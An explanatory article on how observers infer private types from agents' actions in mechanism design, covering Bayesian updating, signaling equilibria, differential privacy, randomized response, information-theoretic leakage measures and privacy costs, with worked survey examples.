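# What a mechanism learns about private data from an agent's actions

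## How an action changes what a mechanism believes

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's actions into an outcome, often with payments. Auctions, elections, price lists and paid surveys are all mechanisms. The participants are agents, and each knows something about herself that the organiser does not, such as how much she would pay for a painting or whether she has a certain illness. Economists call this private knowledge the agent's type. Mechanism design is the study of how to choose rules that lead to a good outcome even though every agent acts in her own interest.

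An agent's action can reveal her private data even if nobody reads her records, because her choice depends on what she knows about herself. *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (Fleischer and Lyu, 2012) studies an analyst who pays people to use their entries in a database. It distinguishes between learning about a person by reading her entry and by inferring the entry from what she does. By the paper's definition, a mechanism has learned about a person when the probability it assigns to some value of her data differs from the probability it assigned at the start. The mechanism's beliefs here are those of whoever runs it. In one of the paper's examples, a database records whether cars have been damaged. The owner of a damaged car loses money on resale if his entry becomes public, so he asks for more money for access to it than the owner of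 an undamaged car does. His price is therefore evidence of the damage, even if the analyst never reads the entry.

### The basic vocabulary

An action is anything an agent does that an observer can see, including a report, a bid, a purchase or a refusal. Silence can also be an action. For example, *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2018) describes a surveyor who makes offers to people on the street and notices when someone walks away, just as she notices when someone says no. A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each type.

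*Truthful Mechanisms for Agents that Value Privacy* (Chen, Chong and colleagues, 2011) uses an election between two candidates as its running example. A voter's type is the candidate she prefers, her action is her vote, and the outcome is the winner. The election is a direct revelation mechanism because voters state their type on the ballot. It is also truthful, meaning that no agent gains by misreporting. If a voter switches to the candidate she likes less, she either doesn't change the outcome or helps that candidate win.

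A mechanism is individually rational if no agent ends up worse off than if she had stayed out. In a paid survey, the payment must at least make up for whatever the respondent loses by taking part. Fleischer and Lyu distinguish a strong version, in which this condition holds for every outcome, from a weaker one, in which it holds only on average over the mechanism's random draws and the other agents' types.

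A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. This is a weaker requirement than truthfulness in the election, where an honest vote is best whatever the other voters do.

### A worked example: the refused survey

Suppose that one person in five has a certain illness. A researcher offers people money to take part in a health survey. She knows from experience that 80% of people without the illness accept, but only 20% of people with it do, since they have more to lose from the use of their records. If a woman she has never met refuses the offer, the researcher should raise her estimate of the chance that the woman is ill from 20% to 50%.

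Before the offer, her belief that the woman is ill was 20%. This is her prior. The belief she should hold after the refusal is her posterior, and Bayes' rule gives it:

P(ill | refuses) = P(ill) × P(refuses | ill) ÷ P(refuses)

The denominator includes refusals from both groups. Ill people who refuse make up 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 of the population, and people without the illness who refuse make up 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The posterior is therefore 0.16 ÷ 0.32, or 50%. If the woman had accepted, the same rule would have given 0.04 ÷ 0.68, or about 5.9%.

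| | Accept | Refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not ill | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |
| Share who are ill | 5.9% | 50% | 20% |

The researcher learned about people's health only from the gap between the two acceptance rates, without reading medical files or asking health questions. An ill person is four times as likely to refuse as a person without the illness, so a refusal multiplies the odds of illness by four, from 1:4 to 1:1. An acceptance divides the original odds by four, to 1:16. An action is informative exactly when its probability differs between types, so if both groups had refused at the same rate, the odds would have stayed at 1:4.

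The posterior also depends on the prior. If only one person in a hundred had the illness and the acceptance rates were the same, a refusal would still quadruple the odds, but the posterior would be only 3.9%. With the original prior, if the woman refuses a second, similar survey, the odds rise to 4 to 1 and the posterior to 80%, provided that her two decisions are independent given her health. This is a strong assumption, since some people turn down every survey for reasons unrelated to illness.

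The two posteriors, weighted by how often each action occurs, average to the prior. A refusal occurs 32% of the time and leads to a belief of 50%, and an acceptance occurs 68% of the time and leads to a belief of 5.9%, so the average is 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.059 = 0.20. This happens because the survey offer sorts the 200 ill people in the table into two columns without adding or removing any. Boursier and Perchet (2020), in *Utility/Privacy Trade-off through the lens of Optimal Transport*, impose the same condition on an agent with any finite number of types. Whatever her strategy, the posterior probability of each type, averaged over her actions, must equal its prior.

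So no offer can make an observer who interprets it correctly more suspicious of the population on average, but an offer can make her more suspicious of the people who are ill. Averaged over what ill people do, the researcher's belief that they are ill rises from 20% to about 41%, while her belief about everyone else falls to about 15%. However, she now thinks each of the 160 people who refused without having the illness has a 50% chance of having it.

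### The observer's belief about the strategy

In the example, the researcher knew how often each group accepts. She needs some belief about this to learn anything from a refusal. A second researcher thinks that ill people and others refuse equally often, so after the same woman's refusal, his belief that she is ill stays at 20%. A third thinks that ill people are short of money and accept 80% of the time, while others accept 20% of the time. He takes the refusal as a sign of good health, and his belief that she is ill drops to 5.9%.

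The woman did the same thing in all three cases. Chen and colleagues conclude that an observer needs a prior about the agent's strategy as well as one about her type, and that what he infers depends on the strategy he believes she is using, whether or not she is using it. Pai and Roth retell a puzzle that illustrates this. Half of the population prefers rye sandwiches and half prefers wheat, the preference is embarrassing, and a shop hands over whatever a customer orders. One customer orders what she likes and another tosses a coin. To an outsider, each is equally likely to order rye or wheat. If he believes that the first customer is also tossing a coin, he learns nothing from her honest order.

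The belief about the strategy can come from past data, as with the first researcher, or from reasoning about incentives. Economists do the latter by treating a situation like the survey as a signaling game, in which a sender who knows her type chooses a signal, and a receiver sees the signal, updates his belief and acts on it. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler, 2026) gives the standard conditions for an equilibrium in such a game. Each type of sender must choose only signals that are best for her given how the receiver responds. The receiver must respond in the way that is best for him given his posterior, which must come from Bayes' rule applied to the strategy the sender is really using. In equilibrium, then, the receiver's belief about the sender's strategy is correct.

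If no type of sender ever uses a certain signal, its probability is zero and Bayes' rule gives zero divided by zero. The equilibrium conditions then allow the receiver to believe anything after seeing that signal. For example, everyone might accept a survey offer only because they expect the researcher to take a refusal as proof of illness. Since nobody refuses, she never sees evidence that could correct this belief.

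### Separating and pooling

Behaviour is separating when each type acts differently, so the action reveals the type. It is pooling when all types act alike, so the action reveals nothing.

*Privacy Games* (Chen, Sheffet and Vadhan, 2014) illustrates the difference between separating and pooling behaviour with a car insurer who gives a client a free coupon and lets her choose between an eyewear shop and a car race. Clients with poor eyesight want the first, and clients who love speed want the second. If each client asks for the coupon she likes, behaviour is separating, and the insurer knows whose premium to raise and why. If every client asks for the eyewear coupon, behaviour is pooling, and the insurer learns nothing beyond his prior. Most work on signaling, which goes back to Michael Spence's model of education as a signal to employers, asks when a signal lets the receiver work out the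 sender's type, which is the bad outcome for an agent with a secret.

The refused survey falls between the two. Both types sometimes accept and sometimes refuse, so neither action reveals the type with certainty, but each changes the researcher's belief. Sahitaj and colleagues call this kind of equilibrium semi-separating. *Privacy Games* defines pooling more loosely, as multiple types possibly taking the same action, so that the receiver cannot be certain. The survey would count as pooling under that definition, even though a refusal raises the probability of illness from 20% to 50%. The stricter sense is more useful for privacy questions, because an observer can learn a great deal without becoming certain.

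Fleischer and Lyu prove that a mechanism learns nothing about people's data from their replies to an offer when every type accepts it with the same probability. For example, if 60% of ill people and 60% of everyone else accept, the researcher learns nothing about illness from either answer, even though people's answers differ. These probabilities can arise without anyone choosing at random. Two people with the same illness may differ in how much they need the money, and their choices look random to a researcher who cannot see that difference.

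### Who is watching

In a truthful direct revelation mechanism, every agent reports her type correctly, so the mechanism is separating. Whether this matters to an agent depends on who sees her report. There may be at least three observers, and they can learn very different things from the same action.

The mechanism's operator usually sees the most. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, and each bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to her. Haupt and Hitzig (2021), in *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, point out that a low bidder therefore discloses her precise valuation, although the auctioneer only needed to know that it fell below a threshold. They cite a lawsuit in which Texas and other plaintiffs alleged that Google had used advertisers' past bids to set individual minimum prices for them in later auctions. Cryptographic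 methods can in principle hide the bids from the operator entirely, but Haupt and Hitzig note that the extra computation is a burden for auctions that run in a fraction of a second.

The other participants see their own results and whatever else the rules show them. Pai and Roth imagine a navigation service that collects every driver's destination and computes all the routes together. Each driver's route then depends slightly on the destinations the others reported. In repeated auctions for advertising space, rival bidders may observe enough bids to estimate how much a competitor values its customers. Boursier and Perchet add that an auction's operator can also be a bidder. Google, for example, runs auction platforms and also bids on them for its clients.

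Outsiders see only the published outcome. Chen and colleagues assume that a trusted party counts the votes in their election, and they ask what the result alone reveals. The result is the winner's name without the tally. An outsider who knew every ballot but one could work out the last from a published tally, but could learn about it from the winner's name only if the race were close enough for that ballot to matter. (Differential privacy, a formal limit on how far one person's data can shift the probability of any result, addresses this kind of leak.) Even so, an outsider who knows that all the voters in a precinct share a preference, but not which one, can infer from the winner's name how each of them voted.

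An outsider's belief can also depend on what the operator chooses to pass on. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, gives an example with a retailer and an insurer. Half of the retailer's customers are keen on its premium product. Half of these keen customers, and a quarter of the rest, would also pay 3 for an insurance policy, while everyone else would pay 1. The insurer earns the most by charging 3 whenever it believes the chance that a customer would pay 3 is above one third. Without information from the retailer, it puts this chance at three eighths, so it charges everyone 3.

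Now the retailer identifies half of its keen customers to the insurer and puts all its other customers in one unlabelled group. For a member of that group, the insurer's belief falls by about four percentage points to exactly one third, and Sun assumes that it then offers the price of 1, a cut of two thirds. The insurer makes this cut without having seen a purchase. For the identified customers, who are a quarter of the total, its belief rises to one half. The average belief across all customers is still three eighths, as it must be.

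Such disclosures also affect some people who took no action. When customers resemble one another, what the retailer reveals about one of them also changes what the insurer believes about the others. Sun shows that this can change the price for a person who never dealt with the retailer.

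## Ways to measure what an action reveals

In the survey example, a refusal raised the researcher's belief that a woman was ill from 20% to 50%, and an acceptance lowered it to 5.9%. It is easier to compare surveys, or to limit what they may reveal, with a single number than with a list of beliefs. Several such measures are in common use, and which of two surveys reveals more can depend on the measure. The measures below all use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat (about 1.44 bits).

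### Differential privacy of a published result

The best-known measure comes from research on databases. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, consider a trusted server that holds sensitive records. When someone asks for a statistic, the server computes the true answer, adds random noise and returns the sum. Differential privacy is a condition on how much the noise must hide. A randomized mechanism M is ε-differentially private if

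P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every set of outputs S and every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record. If ε is 0, the record has no effect on the output. If ε is 0.1, changing the record can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%.

Suppose the researcher wants to publish how many of her respondents are ill. She can add a random whole number k, drawn with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|). One person's record changes the true count by at most one, so it changes the probability of any published total by at most a factor of e^ε. If one record can move the total further, the noise has to spread more widely. Schmutte and Yoder (2026), in *Information Design for Differential Privacy*, give the example of an agency that publishes the number of children under four in a district where each household has at most two. The agency must then use ε/2 in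 place of ε in the noise formula.

*On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* (2008) states differential privacy's guarantee in terms of beliefs. Whatever an outsider already knows, he draws nearly the same conclusions whether or not a given person's data is in the database. He can still learn something about that person. For example, if a differentially private study finds that ill people refuse surveys four times as often as others, an insurer who reads it can infer that a woman who refuses a survey is more likely to be ill, even if she took no part in the study. Differential privacy does not count this as a loss, because her data did not affect the study's result.

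The guarantee also takes the choice of mechanism as given. Schmutte and Yoder point out that an agency that had already seen the database could choose a mechanism that prints that database whatever the input. Its output never varies, so it satisfies the condition with ε = 0, yet it discloses every record. The agency therefore has to commit to a mechanism before it sees the data.

### What the operator still sees

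Suppose the researcher drops the paid offer and asks 1,000 people directly whether they are ill. They answer truthfully, and she publishes the number of ill people with enough noise to satisfy the condition with ε = 0.1. If the respondents' health is independent, the published number can change a reader's odds that any one respondent is ill by at most about 10.5%. But the researcher has all 1,000 answers on file, and she would have them even if she published nothing, which satisfies the condition with ε = 0.

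In *Optimal Privacy-Constrained Mechanisms*, Eilat, Eliaz and Mu (2020) object that differential privacy in mechanism design takes an outsider's perspective, even though somebody has to collect everyone's type to run the mechanism. A limit on the output protects people from the operator only if she can't look at the reports or they trust her not to.

### Differential privacy of the agent's own strategy

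The same condition can limit what the operator learns if it applies one step earlier. Wang, Ying and Zhang (2018), in *The Value of Privacy*, study a data collector whom people do not trust, so each person decides how much noise to put into her own report. They treat her strategy as a mechanism. Its input is her type, which is a single private bit in their model, and its output is her action. They define the privacy level of a strategy σ as

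ζ(σ) = max ln [ P(action in E | type s) ÷ P(action in E | other type) ]

where the maximum is over both types s and all sets of actions E. Declining to take part counts as an action. This is local differential privacy, and the privacy level is the smallest ε for which the strategy satisfies it. A higher level means less privacy.

In the survey example, each answer is four times as likely from one group as from the other, so the privacy level is ln 4, or about 1.39. The ratios for the two answers can differ. If 90% of people without the illness and 50% of ill people accepted, an acceptance would be 1.8 times as likely from someone without the illness, but a refusal would be five times as likely from someone ill. The privacy level would then be ln 5, because the definition uses the most revealing action.

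Local differential privacy also protects people from outsiders. Anything the operator computes from the reports alone reveals no more about a person than her report did, so a published total has the same privacy level ε. The drawback is lower accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people each report their true health status with probability 0.8 and the opposite otherwise, which gives ε = ln 4. The operator's estimate of the number of ill people then has a standard error of about 21. If the operator instead collected honest answers and added noise only to the total, the published count could give the same privacy against outsiders with a standard error of about 1.

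### From ε to a limit on beliefs

Bayes' rule links the privacy level to the observer's beliefs. Dividing the posterior probability of illness after an action a by the posterior probability of no illness cancels P(a), which leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × P(a | ill) ÷ P(a | not ill)

If the strategy's privacy level is ε, the last ratio lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so the posterior odds are within a factor of e^ε of the prior odds, whatever the prior was. With ε = ln 4 and prior odds of 1:4, the posterior odds are between 1:16 and 1:1. In the survey, one answer gives posterior odds of 1:16 and the other gives 1:1.

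Privacy levels add up over several actions if the choices are independent given the person's type, so many small levels can make a large total. Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, cite a finding that Apple's system for collecting user data under local differential privacy had a small ε for each piece of data but allowed a total of up to 16 per day. At that level, the odds can change by a factor of almost nine million.

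Schmutte and Yoder use this link between ε and beliefs to give an equivalent definition of differential privacy. A mechanism is ε-differentially private exactly when, for any two databases that differ in one entry, every output it can produce changes the log of their odds by at most ε. This condition defines a set of allowed posteriors, which is an interval when there is one person with one private bit. In the survey, the interval runs from 5.9% to 50%, and the only posteriors the survey produces are the two endpoints. No other strategy with a privacy level of ln 4 can give the researcher more information, because its posteriors would also have to lie in this interval and average to the prior of 20%.

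The alternative definition is useful because it lets a designer choose a distribution of posterior beliefs instead of choosing noise directly. Schmutte and Yoder apply it to a district that plans school places from published data about 100 households. With ε = 1, standard noise around the true number of young children leaves the district with an expected squared error of 5.09. The mechanism derived from the best distribution of permitted posteriors lowers the error to 3.78, using the whole database rather than only the total. But Schmutte and Yoder prove that noise around the true count is optimal when the statistic is a count of yes-or-no records and users regard the households as interchangeable.

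Schmutte and Yoder note that, for one person in a larger database, the limit on odds follows from differential privacy if the observer regards people's types as independent. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) reviews similar results for a strong adversary, usually one who already knows every record except the target's. Without such assumptions the limit can fail. If five members of a household always catch an infection together, learning about one of them means learning about all five, and the odds can change by a factor of up to e^(5ε).

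### Randomized response

People can achieve a chosen privacy level with a simple device that is much older than the definition. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed it to reduce refusals and lies in surveys on sensitive subjects. Each interviewee gets a spinner that points to group A with probability p and to group B otherwise. She spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to her group. The interviewer hears a yes or a no without knowing which group it refers to.

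Warner also describes a mathematically equivalent version, in which the interviewee makes a statement about her group that is true with probability p and false otherwise. Randomized response now usually means this version, with p above one half. Its privacy level is ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is zero at p = 1/2, where the answers carry no information, and grows without limit as p approaches 1. Telling the truth 20% of the time reveals as much as telling it 80% of the time, because the interviewer can reverse every answer.

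The survey example has the form of randomized response with p = 0.8. If a refusal stands for "ill" and an acceptance for "not ill", then each group gives the matching answer 80% of the time. Warner's method for estimating the size of a group therefore works here too. If a share π of the population is ill, the share who refuse is πp + (1 − π)(1 − p), and solving for π gives

π = (share who refuse + p − 1) ÷ (2p − 1) = (0.32 − 0.2) ÷ 0.6 = 0.2

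So the researcher could use the refusals alone to work out that 20% of people are ill, as long as she knew p. In Warner's design she knows p because she made the spinner. In the survey, the 80% comes from differences between people rather than from a spinner, and it could change if she offered more money. Wang and colleagues also use the term only for people who always report one of the two types, so under their definition a refusal would be a third action.

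Randomized response needs more interviews than direct questions that everyone answers honestly. With p = 0.75 and half the population in group A, Warner calculates that a standard error of five percentage points takes about 400 interviews instead of 100. But some people lie when asked directly. If 60% of the population belongs to group A and a tenth of them deny it, randomized response with 1,000 interviews and p = 0.7 has 40% of the mean squared error of direct questions. This calculation assumes that the spinner makes everyone answer honestly, which Warner believed needed to be tested by experiment.

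### Kullback–Leibler divergence and mutual information

Differential privacy limits the change in odds for every prior at once. Another approach starts from what the observer already believes. Eilat, Eliaz and Mu (2021), in *Bayesian privacy*, argue that a loss of privacy is always relative to existing knowledge. Someone whose criminal conviction is public loses no privacy by mentioning it. They measure the loss from an action by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the observer's posterior and prior, which is

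D(posterior ‖ prior) = Σ posterior(t) × ln [ posterior(t) ÷ prior(t) ]

where the sum is over the types t. The divergence is zero if the belief doesn't change and positive otherwise. In the survey, the two possible answers give

- refusal: 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.223 nats
- acceptance: 0.059 × ln(0.059 ÷ 0.2) + 0.941 × ln(0.941 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.081 nats

Eilat and colleagues define the ex post loss as the largest divergence over all actions, which here is the 0.223 nats from a refusal. By convention, they assign zero divergence to an action that no type takes. So if everyone accepts because they fear what a refusal would suggest, the survey has no privacy loss by this measure.

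Their ex ante loss is the average divergence, weighted by how often each action occurs. In the survey it is 0.32 × 0.223 + 0.68 × 0.081, or about 0.126 nats. This average equals the mutual information between type and action, a standard quantity in information theory:

I(T; A) = Σ P(t, a) × ln [ P(t, a) ÷ (P(t) × P(a)) ]

The sum is over all four combinations of type and action. Mutual information is also the average reduction in the observer's uncertainty, measured by Shannon entropy. Before the offer, the researcher's uncertainty about a person's health is 0.500 nats. Afterwards it is 0.374 nats on average, so the survey removes about a quarter of it.

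KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of the types, not on what the types mean. Suppose a certificate proved to the researcher that a woman did not have the illness. The researcher's belief that the woman was healthy would rise from 80% to 100%, and the divergence would be ln(1 ÷ 0.8), which is also 0.223 nats. By this measure, a woman loses exactly as much privacy from a certificate of good health as from a refusal that makes her look equally likely to be ill or healthy.

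Eilat and colleagues use KL divergence to cap what a seller may learn from buyers' choices. They deliberately chose a measure that ignores how similar types are, because a regulator often can't predict how a firm will use its data, and any notion of distance between types would suit some uses and not others. For example, knowing that someone lives on one of two adjacent streets in Provo, Utah, reveals more than knowing that they live on either a street in Los Angeles or one in New York. With body weight, the more distant possibilities reveal more, since knowing that someone is either extremely obese or extremely underweight is more informative than knowing that they weigh either 150 or 160 pounds. Researchers dispute whether mutual information also describes how much disclosure harms an agent.

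### Pointwise maximal leakage

Saeidian and colleagues start from an adversary who tries to guess something about a person. They ask by what factor an observed action raises his chance of guessing correctly, and take the worst case over everything he might want to guess. The result is the pointwise maximal leakage of the action:

ℓ(a) = ln max [ posterior(t) ÷ prior(t) ]

with the maximum over the types t. After a refusal, the probability of illness has risen by a factor of 2.5 and the probability of no illness has fallen, so the leakage is ln 2.5, or about 0.92. After an acceptance, the probability of no illness has risen by a factor of about 1.18, so the leakage is about 0.16.

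This definition also covers adversaries who care about some correct guesses more than others. For example, an insurer might gain only if he correctly identifies an ill customer. He is right 20% of the time if he flags a customer at random and 50% of the time if he flags one who refused, so his expected gain is 2.5 times as high in the second case. Saeidian and colleagues prove that no other adversary's expected gain rises by a larger factor, as long as his gains are never negative.

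When a type is rare, the leakage of an action is close to its effect on the odds of that type. For a strategy with privacy level ε and a rarest type with prior probability p_min, Saeidian and colleagues show that the leakage is at most −ln(p_min + e^(−ε)(1 − p_min)), and that randomized response can reach this bound. For the survey, the formula gives −ln(0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) = ln 2.5, as before. The bound rises to ε as p_min approaches zero, so leakage cannot exceed the privacy level under any prior. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) describes pointwise maximal leakage as a generalization of local differential privacy.

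*Privacy Guarantee for Nash Equilibrium Computation of Aggregative Games* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the measure to games in which each player's costs depend on her own choice and the average of everyone's choices. In a vaccination game, for example, the benefit of a vaccine depends on how many other people are vaccinated. The players want to find an equilibrium without revealing their cost functions. In each round, every player broadcasts an estimate of the average choice with added noise, then updates her own choice. An adversary who sees all the broadcasts tries to infer the cost functions.

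Cheng and colleagues find that, for the players' data as a whole, pointwise maximal leakage gives a tighter limit than differential privacy when the prior is known, so the players can add less noise for the same protection. They also construct cases with correlated data in which the leakage about a single player is certain to exceed the limit that differential privacy gives, for the same reason as in the household with a shared infection. The players in this model follow a set algorithm, so the results concern the messages they exchange, not the strategic choice of what to reveal.

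### How the measures disagree

The table shows the measures for the same survey when the illness is rarer or more common. The acceptance rates stay at 20% for ill people and 80% for everyone else. The KL divergence and leakage values are for the more revealing action.

| Share of people who are ill | 1% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after a refusal | 3.9% | 50% | 80% |
| Privacy level (ε) | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
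| Largest KL divergence | 0.024 | 0.223 | 0.193 |
| Mutual information | 0.008 | 0.126 | 0.193 |
| Pointwise maximal leakage | 1.36 | 0.92 | 0.47 |

The privacy level depends only on the agent's strategy, so it is the same in every column. This is useful when observers have different priors or when nobody knows what an attacker already believes. The other measures depend on the prior in different ways. As the illness gets rarer, mutual information falls towards zero, because the researcher is already nearly certain that anyone she meets is healthy and a refusal barely changes that. Leakage rises, because a refusal almost quadruples the small chance that the woman is ill. The quadrupling would matter to an insurer who charges in proportion to risk, but not to one who rejects only customers who are probably ill.

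The measures also differ in how they treat disclosures that are large but rare. Suppose that one ill person in a hundred declines the researcher's offer and explains that she is ill, while everyone else accepts. Only two people in a thousand do this, but the researcher learns for certain that they are ill. The mutual information is about 0.003 nats, roughly a fortieth of that in the original survey. The largest KL divergence and the leakage are both ln 5, or 1.61, the maximum for this prior, and the privacy level is infinite. A regulator who limited mutual information would prefer this survey to the original, but one who limited any of the other three measures would prefer the original.

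An average can severely understate the risk from rare but revealing outputs. Eilat and colleagues acknowledge that their average measure is lenient in this way, and *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) gives this reason for measuring leakage separately for each output.

The worst case can also be misleading. Saeidian and colleagues construct an example with n equally likely types and n possible actions. One type never takes the first action and chooses evenly among the rest, while every other type chooses evenly among all of them. With n = 100, someone who takes the first action rules out only one of the 100 types, and no action has a leakage above about 0.01. But because one of the probabilities is zero, the privacy level is infinite, as it would be if everyone announced their type. Saeidian and colleagues call this overly pessimistic. An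 infinite level is less pessimistic for a person who needs to be able to claim the type that her action has ruled out.

### Scoring a release by an adversary's losses

None of these measures takes into account that it may be worse for people if an observer learns that they are ill than if he learns that they are healthy. Bell, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy*, propose a score that does. They imagine three people. Alice holds the data and decides how to release something based on it. Bob uses the release to estimate a quantity that Alice wants the public to know. Eve uses it to guess the sensitive data. Bob and Eve each have a loss function, which sets how costly each kind of mistake is, and each makes the best decision given the release. Alice then minimises

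Bob's expected loss − λ × Eve's expected loss

where λ is the weight she gives to privacy. She has to average over all the data she might have seen, because what Bob and Eve infer from a release depends on what she would have released in other cases.

Bell and colleagues' main example is a stylised medical study with a single patient, represented by a coin toss. The coin is either fair or always lands tails, with equal probability, and heads stands for having the sensitive condition. Bob guesses which coin it is and loses 1 if he is wrong. Eve guesses the result of the toss, and loses 1 if she wrongly guesses heads and 10 if she wrongly guesses tails. If Alice publishes the result, Eve loses nothing and Bob's expected loss is 0.25. If Alice publishes nothing, Eve always guesses heads, so her expected loss is 0.75, and Bob's is 0.5. They set λ to 1/3, which gives both options a score of 0.25,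 where lower is better.

Alice can do better with randomized response, reporting the opposite of the true result with probability ω. If ω is small, Eve does best to guess tails when Alice reports tails. Once ω reaches 3/13, or about 23%, Eve can do no better than always guessing heads, so her expected loss is the same as if Alice had published nothing. Bob still learns something, and his expected loss is about 0.37. This value of ω is the best choice, with a score of about 0.115 and a privacy level of ln(10/3), or about 1.20. The score can therefore be used to choose ω, whereas differential privacy can confirm that a given ω meets a chosen limit.

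The best possible release is asymmetric. If the toss is tails, Alice always sends one signal. If it is heads, she sends that same signal 30% of the time and a different one 70% of the time. Eve still can't do better than always guessing heads, so her expected loss stays at 0.75, but Bob's falls to 0.325 and the score falls to 0.075.

This solution also exposes a weakness in the approach. Alice sends the second signal only when the toss is heads, so anyone who sees it knows that the patient has the condition. That happens in 17.5% of all cases, and the mechanism's privacy level is infinite. The score doesn't count this disclosure because Eve would have guessed heads anyway. An adversary who could act on how sure he was, for example by setting a price, would benefit from it. Bell and colleagues note that if Eve can adjust her decision continuously, any informative release will change it.

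In the refused survey example, the measured privacy loss depends on the choice of adversary. An adversary might want only to guess a person's health correctly and lose 1 for either kind of mistake. Without the survey, he would guess that everyone is healthy and be wrong 20% of the time. With the survey, he is still wrong 20% of the time, because a person who refuses is equally likely to be ill or healthy. By this score, the survey causes no privacy loss. An adversary with Eve's losses from the coin example would treat everyone as ill before the survey, with an expected loss of 0.8. Afterwards, he would treat those who accepted as healthy, and his expected loss would fall to 0.56.

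## How privacy loss enters an agent's decision

A measure of what an observer learns does not by itself predict what anyone will do. For that, economists also need to know how much the agent minds the disclosure, compared with what she stands to gain. They usually subtract a privacy cost from her value for the outcome:

utility = value of the outcome − privacy cost

Both terms are measured in the same unit, such as dollars, so a large enough gain can make up for a loss of privacy. Chen and colleagues use this form for simplicity. They also allow the privacy term to be a benefit, because some people like others to learn flattering things about them.

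Privacy loss depends on the rules as well as the result, whereas an ordinary preference depends only on the result. Suppose a voter's favourite candidate wins. If the rules ignored her ballot, the result reveals nothing about her, but if her ballot alone decided the election, the result reveals how she voted. A designer who changes the rules therefore also changes what people prefer.

Xiao (2012), in *Is Privacy Compatible with Truthfulness?*, gives an example of what can go wrong if a designer ignores this cost. People who live along a road report where their homes are, and an agency builds a hospital at the median location. Nobody can bring the hospital closer by lying. A woman living east of the median doesn't move it by naming a place farther east, and can only push it away from her by naming a place west of the median. Xiao adds random noise to the number of residents at each location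 before finding the median, which makes the choice of site differentially private, apart from a tiny probability of failure.

Suppose the agency also publishes the noisy numbers so that others can use them. The numbers are differentially private too, and honesty is still best for anyone who cares only about distance. But in a large town, one report hardly ever affects the site. Xiao shows that the loss from naming the same place wherever she lives can shrink exponentially for a resident as the town grows, while the information disclosed by honest reports doesn't shrink. If she counts her privacy loss as not much less than ε, she does better by lying.

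### A cost proportional to ε

*Selling Privacy at Auction* (Ghosh and Roth, 2011) gives the simplest model. An analyst buys the use of medical records that a hospital already holds, so patients can't lie about their health, only about how much they mind losing privacy. A patient's privacy cost is v·ε, where ε is the privacy parameter of the analyst's computation and v varies by patient.

Their argument for this form starts from later events that may depend on the published result, such as an insurer turning the patient down or a salesman calling her during dinner. If the result is ε-differentially private, using her record changes the probability of each event by at most a factor of e^ε. If her expected future utility was originally v, it then changes by at most (e^ε − 1)v, which is close to vε when ε is small. For example, if v is $1,000 and ε is 0.1, she loses at most about $105, and the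 approximation vε gives $100. Nissim and Xiao, in *Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy*, derive a limit about twice as large for someone whose future may hold losses as well as gains.

This argument doesn't require anyone to predict how others will use the result, but it gives only an upper limit. In *Privacy-Aware Mechanism Design* (2011), Nissim, Orlandi and Smorodinsky point out that ε describes the most revealing result a mechanism could produce, which may be very unlikely. The typical effect on a person can be much smaller, and it can depend on other people's data.

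The value v may itself reveal private data, like the price asked by the owner of the damaged car. Ghosh and Roth prove that if agents also bear a cost for what their stated v discloses, no individually rational direct revelation mechanism can produce a useful estimate.

### The street-corner paradox

*Take it or Leave it* (Ligett and Roth, 2012) describes a further problem with any cost that depends on ε alone. A surveyor offers a woman on a street corner $100 to take part in a survey. He promises ε-differential privacy for both her decision and any answers she gives. One would expect her to weigh the $100 against the cost of handing over her data.

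The privacy parameter ε is a property of the surveyor's procedure, and it covers everything the person being surveyed might do, including refusing to take part. If her privacy cost is some function f(ε), she bears the same cost whether she accepts or refuses, so she should accept any positive payment, even one cent. She also bears the full cost as soon as the surveyor asks her, even if he never gets her data. Ligett and Roth consider both implications unrealistic and conclude that the cost has to depend on what the person does.

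Their solution is to divide the survey into two stages. The first uses only her decision to accept or refuse, with privacy parameter ε₁. The second uses her answers, with parameter ε₂, and someone who refused bears no cost from it. If c is her cost function and p is the payment, then

- refusing gives her −c(g(ε₁))
- accepting gives her p − c(ε₂ + g(ε₁))

The function g describes how much her decision reveals about her health. g(ε₁) is 0 if her willingness to take part is unrelated to her health, and ε₁ if knowing one means knowing the other.

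Suppose her cost is $100 per unit of ε and both parameters are 0.1. If her decision reveals nothing, refusing is free and accepting costs her $10. If her decision reveals her health completely, refusing costs $10 and accepting costs $20. Either way, accepting costs $10 more than refusing, so she turns down offers below $10. But in the second case, accepting an offer of $11 leaves her $9 worse off than if the surveyor had never stopped her. Ligett and Roth's survey is therefore not individually rational in the usual sense, because people cannot avoid hearing the offer and even refusing it can reveal private information.

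### Mutual information and the sandwich paradox

Xiao concludes that an agent's privacy loss must depend on her whole strategy, including what she would have done with a different type, and not only on her type and the outcome. Suppose an ill woman tells a researcher she is ill, where her type is her health. She may be honest, or she may be someone who would have said so whatever her health. Her words are the same in both cases, but they reveal something about her health only if she is honest.

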